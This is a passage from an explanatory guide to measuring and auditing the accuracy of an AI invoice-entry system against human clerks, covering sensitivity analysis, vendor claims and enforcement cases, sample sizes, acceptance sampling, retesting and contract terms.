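The clerks leave the most silent errors but the least repair work. With these numbers, their errors take less total time to fix than those of the AI system with software checks if a serious error takes more than about two and a half times as long to fix as a minor one.

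The AI system made 12 serious errors in the invented test and the clerks made six, but this is very little evidence that the AI system is more prone to them. If both were equally prone to serious errors, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about one test in four. A real office with these results should check more bank accounts and amounts before deciding.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. Pan and colleagues point out that most failures of AI agents are benign but a few are catastrophic, and one very large payment to a stranger could outweigh a year of minor corrections.

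Repeated payments raise the cost further. A wrong account number stays in the supplier's file, like the contamination in Wang and colleagues' model, and each payment run uses it again. If each wrong payment has a 50% chance of leading somebody to discover the error, the office will make two wrong payments on average. If the chance is 10%, it will make ten.

### Which assumptions reverse the ranking

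In Bell and Swain's example, the operators had an 8.2% chance of failing. Accounting for an alarm that might remind them of a missed step lowered it to 7.3%. Making two hard-to-read displays clearer lowered it further, to 4.2%, because misreading those displays was the largest source of error. The same kind of test shows which assumptions matter in the invoice office.

The next table compares the clerks with the AI system and software checks. It changes one assumption at a time and gives the value at which the ranking reverses, first by number of silent errors and then by repair time.

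| Assumption | Value used | Clerks leave fewer silent errors if it is | AI leaves less repair work if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks' error rate | 0.5% | below 0.38% | above 1.2% |
| AI system's error rate | 0.3% | above 0.39% | below 0.13% |
| Share of errors the clerks flag | 20% | above 39% | no value |
| Share of errors the AI system flags | 30% | below 9% | above 71% |
| Share the second clerk misses | 40% | below 31% | above 96% |
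| Share the software misses | 58% | above 76% | below 24% |
| Clerks' errors that are serious | 10% | no effect | above 25% |
| AI errors that are serious | 33% | no effect | below 13% |
| Cost of a serious error compared with a minor one | 100 times | no effect | below 2.5 times |

The ranking by number is fragile. It would reverse with the pooled single-entry rate of 0.29% for the clerks, or with a second clerk whose misses were independent of the first clerk's errors.

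The ranking by repair time is more robust. It holds for any clerical error rate up to 1.2%, and would hold even if a second clerk caught only one error in 20. The assumption most likely to reverse it is the share of the AI system's errors that are serious, which would have to fall from 33% to 13%. That is a large change, but this share is among the least certain numbers in the comparison.

Two smaller changes could also reverse the ranking together, though neither would be enough alone. If the AI system got 0.2% of fields wrong and flagged 60% of its errors, its repair time would fall to about 320 hours, just below the clerks' 350.

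If the person reviewing the AI system's entries missed only 30% of errors, that arrangement would leave 126 silent errors, the fewest of the three. Repairs would still take about 430 hours, because a third of those errors would be serious.

The software checks would help more if they targeted the serious errors, by testing account numbers and comparing amounts with purchase orders. If they caught 90% of the serious errors that the AI system didn't flag, 14 would remain and the repair time would fall to about 160 hours. The same checks would also cut the clerks' repair time to about 40 hours.

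If typing an invoice takes three minutes and checking it takes one, the clerks would need 667 hours on top of repair time. With the better checks, the total would be about 710 hours for the clerks and 170 for the AI system, including the time to resolve the system's flags but not its price. With the original checks, the totals would be about 1,020 and 840 hours. The AI system would then save about 180 hours but make about 50 additional serious errors. If each of those errors also lost the office more than three and a half hours' pay in money it couldn't recover, the saving would disappear.

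## Auditing a vendor's accuracy claim

The comparisons so far assume the AI system's error rate is known, but an office choosing a system usually has only the vendor's figure. Suppose a vendor tells the invoice office that its system is "99.9% accurate". That figure could mean very different numbers of errors in the office's 200,000 fields.

| What the 99.9% covers | What the office could get |
|---|---|
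| Every field, before correction | 200 wrong fields |
| Characters, at eight per field | 200 to 1,600 wrong fields |
| Clean, printed invoices only | 740 wrong fields, if the system gets 1% wrong on the other 30% of invoices |
| Only the 80% of fields the system completes | 160 silent errors, and 40,000 fields for clerks to enter |
| Fields after a reviewer has caught nine errors in ten | 2,000 wrong fields without the reviewer |

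The vendor may add that the system makes a tenth as many mistakes as people, which assumes that clerks get 1% of fields wrong. Measured against the pooled human error rates, the system would make about a third as many mistakes as clerks using single entry (0.29%) and only about 30% fewer than clerks using double entry (0.14%). The vendor's figure could also describe a model that it has since replaced.

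### More accurate than trained staff

Elicit is an AI tool that extracts data from research papers. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) says that its developer reported 13% to 26% higher accuracy than trained research staff. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the upper figure is possible only if the staff got at most 79% of answers right, or 74% if the developer meant percentage points. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, people extracting data on their own got 89% right, though the tasks may have differed. A buyer who sees such a claim should ask for the human score as well as the difference.

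Bianchi and colleagues compared Elicit's answers with those of human reviewers for seven variables in each of 20 clinical trials.

| Elicit's answer compared with the human answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| More correct information | 29.3% |
| Equal | 20.7% |
| Partly equal, with important information missing | 45.7% |
| Different or wrong | 4.3% |

A vendor could report this result as 96% accuracy by counting only the last row as errors, but the figure drops to 50% if incomplete answers also count as errors. The scores also varied by variable. Elicit gave more information than the reviewers about the study design in all 20 trials, but its account of the treatment's effects was incomplete in 19.

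The study can't confirm or refute the developer's claim, because the researchers treated the human answers as correct. The study is also small, and they chose the trials for convenience. They ran Elicit in August and September 2024, and the developer has changed the product since.

Elicit scored better in another independent test, partly because of how the test counted answers. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, reported 92% precision and recall on 90 answers from 30 papers. They excluded scanned papers, so an office that receives many scanned invoices would learn little from the result. They also counted an answer as right if only one data point was missing. Elicit's answers were complete 89% of the time. It scored 77% on the variable that differed from review to review, and four of the 90 answers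 contained incorrect data.

### Two enforcement cases

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that writes clinical summaries for hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) quotes its marketing as saying the product "summarizes, charts, and drafts clinical notes" so that doctors and nurses don't have to. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000.

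In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies. The state alleged that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. This allegation is weaker evidence than a measured error rate, and Pieces denied any wrongdoing. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the agreement included no financial penalty and that the company accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement.

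The main requirement, described in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), is that for five years Pieces must either disclose what any advertised metric means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations and potentially harmful uses. Under the *Texas Business and Commerce Code* (FindLaw), an agreement of this kind isn't an admission of a violation, but breaking it counts as initial evidence of one.

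A rate of 1 per 100,000 would be very hard to establish by counting errors. If the unit is a summary, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough, but someone with medical knowledge would have had to check them.

The second case involves Workado, which sells software that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) document *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model's training suited it only to academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. In tests on non-academic AI-generated text, the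 model was right about 53% of the time, little better than chance. An invoice reader tuned to one country's printed invoices could fail in the same way on another country's.

The order bars Workado from making accuracy claims about its AI detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence, "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". The company must keep that evidence and describe it on its website within a day of making a claim. It also had to email customers about the order and must file compliance reports. The order covers only tools for detecting AI-generated content, so it wouldn't apply if Workado started selling an invoice reader.

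Both cases ended in agreements, so no court decided whether the claims were false.

### Legal research without hallucinations

The most thorough independent check of a vendor claim concerns legal research. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at its rival Thomson Reuters said the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of the companies' products on 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance so that they couldn't pick them to suit the result.

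The three products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. All of them did better than GPT-4 without a legal database. LexisNexis's product answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Thomson Reuters's two products answered 42% and about 20% accurately.

Much of the gap between claim and result comes from differing definitions of "hallucination". LexisNexis's claim could be true in the narrow sense that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues also counted false statements and citations to real sources that didn't support the answer. When they asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, the LexisNexis product linked to a real case decided by someone else. Similarly, an invoice vendor could truthfully promise "no invented values" for a system that often copies the delivery date into the invoice date field.

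The least accurate product gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of the questions. Its hallucination rate was among the lower ones, but nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

LexisNexis later advertised that, in the study, its product gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. The ratio is correct, but it doesn't show that the LexisNexis product hallucinated at least 17% of the time.

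Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test whether the vendors had solved hallucination, so these percentages don't estimate how often lawyers encounter it in daily work. One clear failure is still enough to refute a claim of "hallucination-free". The products have also changed since 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the results because they appear to describe older versions.

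AI did better in a later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four outscored the lawyers. However, Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to be the better ones.

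### Drawing the sample

An office can avoid most of these problems by testing the system on its own invoices. Before the test, the office writes down what counts as an error and which errors are serious, following the counting rules described earlier.

The office then draws the sample itself, at random, from all the invoices it received in a recent period. If the vendor chooses the documents, the measured accuracy may apply only to easy ones. The sample must include invoices that the system processed without flagging anything.

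A simple random sample of 400 invoices might contain only a few large ones. To avoid this, the office can divide the invoices into groups by type and value, and sample each group separately. The next table shows an invented result for invoices with 20 fields each.

| Group | Fields in group | Fields checked | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, under £10,000 | 140,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 140 |
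| Poor scan or handwritten, under £10,000 | 40,000 | 3,000 | 24 | 0.8% | 320 |
| £10,000 or more | 20,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% | 40 |
| Total | 200,000 | 8,000 | 31 | | 500 |

The estimated error rate is 500 ÷ 200,000, or 0.25%. Dividing the 31 errors by the 8,000 fields checked gives 0.39%, which is too high because the office deliberately checked a larger share of the difficult invoices. The vendor's 0.1% is right for ordinary printed invoices, but the poor scans and handwritten invoices produce nearly two-thirds of the errors.

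After blind adjudication, the office reports a 95% confidence interval along with its estimated error rate. If the fields are treated as independent, the interval is roughly 0.15% to 0.35%. The vendor's claim of 99.9% accuracy implies an error rate of 0.1%, which is below that range, so the claim doesn't hold for this office's mix of invoices. The interval is approximate because the first group has only three errors.

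### How many fields to check

Many audits of a good system will find few errors or none. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n fields is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

To support a claim of 99.9% accuracy, the office needs to check about 3,000 fields, or 150 invoices, without finding an error. Each error it finds raises the number of fields required.

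| Errors found | Fields needed to support 99.9% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,750 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The office should decide in advance how many fields to check. If it kept adding fields until the result looked good, it could no longer have 95% confidence in the limit.

A clean sample of 150 invoices is much weaker evidence about any single field. It contains only 150 bank account numbers, so the upper limit on their error rate is about 2%, or 200 wrong accounts in 10,000 invoices. To support 99.9% accuracy for account numbers, the office would have to check them on 3,000 invoices. The checker would read only one field on each, so this is more feasible than it sounds.

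Comparing two error rates takes more work than testing one against a limit. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

fields per side ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose the office wants to know whether the system matches double entry at 0.14% or only single entry at 0.29%. The formula gives about 15,000 fields, or 750 invoices, for each side. At those rates, the two sides would have about 21 and 44 errors. With only 100 invoices each, they would average about three and six errors, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

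Clustering raises these sample sizes. If errors on the same invoice have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect for 20 fields is 1.95, so the 3,000 fields become 5,850 and the 15,000 become about 29,000. Checking one random field on each of 3,000 invoices would remove the clustering within invoices, but errors could still cluster by supplier.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A test that allows no errors protects the buyer, but it also rejects many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the rate the vendor promised, has only a 22% chance of processing 3,000 fields without a mistake.

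Acceptance sampling, which manufacturers have long used to inspect deliveries, balances the two risks. The buyer and seller agree on a sample size and a maximum number of errors. If the sample has more errors than that, the buyer rejects the whole batch. The table gives the chance that a batch passes under two plans.

| True error rate | 3,000 fields, no errors allowed | 4,000 fields, up to seven errors allowed |
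|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | almost 100% |
| 0.05% | 22% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 45% |
| 0.3% | 0.01% | 9% |

Under the second plan, a vendor whose system is exactly as accurate as promised has a 5% risk of failing, and the office has a 9% risk of accepting a batch with three times the promised error rate. A batch with twice the promised error rate would pass almost half the time, so passing once doesn't prove that a batch is 99.9% accurate. Passing several batches is stronger evidence, because a system with an error rate of 0.2% would have less than a 10% chance of passing three in a row.

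ISO 2859-1, an international standard for this type of inspection, provides tables of such plans and sets rules for tightening inspection after several batches fail. The plans assume random samples. A vendor who knows which invoices the office will check could have staff correct those first.

### After an update

A passed audit applies to the system the office tested. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They add that the evidence may no longer be valid when any part of the system changes, and recommend retesting the affected parts after a change to the model, instructions, tools or workflow. For the invoice office, new text-recognition software or a large new supplier would also be good reasons to retest.

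The office can reuse the 400 invoices and have the adjudicator check only the answers that changed. If the new version corrects 10 of the old errors and makes 25 new ones, the adjudicator checks 35 fields instead of 8,000, and the number of errors rises from 31 to 46. If the two versions were equally accurate and the changes were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one test in 60.

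The old invoices can't be the only test, because a vendor who has seen the errors can fix them one by one without improving the system on other documents. Magesh and colleagues kept half of their questions private partly for this reason. An office can add a hundred new invoices to each retest without telling the vendor which ones are new.

Vendors may also change a product without telling customers. Magesh and colleagues noticed that answers, particularly from the LexisNexis product, changed during their study. Running a small fixed set of invoices through the product every month would reveal many such changes, although some AI systems give slightly different answers each time even when the product hasn't changed.

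### Rules in late 2026

The most direct rule on accuracy claims is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and their providers to state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum figure. It also wouldn't apply to most clerical systems, because the high-risk list covers areas such as employment and access to public benefits. Ordinary invoice entry isn't on the list, but a system that helps decide benefit claims could be.

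The rule doesn't apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the deadline for the listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the EU mostly gave itself more time and left the Act's requirements for high-risk systems largely unchanged.

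In the United States, general consumer-protection law already applies to accuracy claims. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the FTC expects companies to have evidence for a claim when they make it. States have similar laws, such as the one Texas used against Pieces. Magesh and colleagues add that companies can face private lawsuits for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act.

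None of these laws specifies how many documents a vendor must test. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes the standard of evidence for AI performance claims as still developing. Enforcement also comes after customers have bought the product, so an office can't rely on it in place of a test.

Technical guidance is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends presenting accuracy figures with the test method and a realistic test set that represents the expected use, but it doesn't set a sample size or pass mark. Pan and colleagues also describe a 2026 NIST draft, TEVV-Athlon, which has evaluators state their objectives, build a test for the particular setting, take measurements and then question the resulting evidence.

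A vendor may instead point to a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The certificate concerns how the company manages its AI and isn't evidence of any particular error rate.

### Vendors' replies

Vendors have some fair objections to independent tests. Thomson Reuters responded to the study of legal tools by saying that its own testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", and that the researchers had asked types of questions it rarely or never saw. The company had tested hundreds of real questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

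That is a sound way to grade answers, and accuracy does vary between customers. But outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between 90% and 42% comes from the questions and how much from the grading rules. Even by the company's own figure, about one answer in ten was inaccurate. The reply supports testing the product on each buyer's own documents more than it supports trusting an average over other people's documents.

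Testing also takes a lot of work. Lerner, a reporter for Law360 Pulse, quotes Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, as calling such an evaluation "incredibly resource-intensive". Ho argued that companies have a responsibility to supply evidence for their claims. Checking invoices takes far less work than checking legal answers, but at five minutes per invoice, the 400-invoice audit would still take about 33 hours. If a small office finds that too much for a cheap product, it could check only account numbers and amounts.

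Confidentiality doesn't prevent an audit. A vendor can't hand over other customers' invoices, and it may have good reasons to keep its model and instructions secret, but the auditor needs only the buyer's documents and the system's answers. Yet Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to one product three times before they published their first results, and LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated queries. When Thomson Reuters later granted access, the researchers found that this product had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

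Pieces said that its industry lacks a common way to classify hallucinations by risk. That makes vendors hard to compare, but a company can still publish its own definition of "severe" beside the rate.

### Terms to ask for

A buyer can put many of these protections into the contract. The Pieces settlement is a useful model for the definitions, and the Workado order for the evidence. The figures below are examples for the invoice office.

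| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of an error | Any wrong, missing or invented field in the system's output before a person corrects it, with wrong accounts and amounts classed as serious |
| Accuracy and coverage | At most 0.1% of unflagged fields wrong, with at least 90% of all fields left unflagged |
| Acceptance test | 4,000 unflagged fields per quarter, chosen at random by the office, with no more than seven errors, and a separate test for account numbers |
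| Access | Permission to run tests in bulk, use an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish the results |
| Changes | 30 days' notice of any change to the model, instructions or text recognition, with the old version available until the office has retested |
| Records | The version, answer and any flag or confidence score for every field, for as long as the office keeps the invoice |
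| Use of test documents | No training or tuning on the invoices in the audit |
| Remedies | The vendor corrects a failed batch and pays for the next audit, and the office can leave without penalty after two failures in a row |

A small office probably won't get all of this from a large vendor. The most important terms to get are permission to test and notice of changes, because the office can do the rest of the audit itself with invoices it already has. If the vendor refuses even those, a paid trial on last quarter's invoices would at least let the office measure the error rate itself before it signs.
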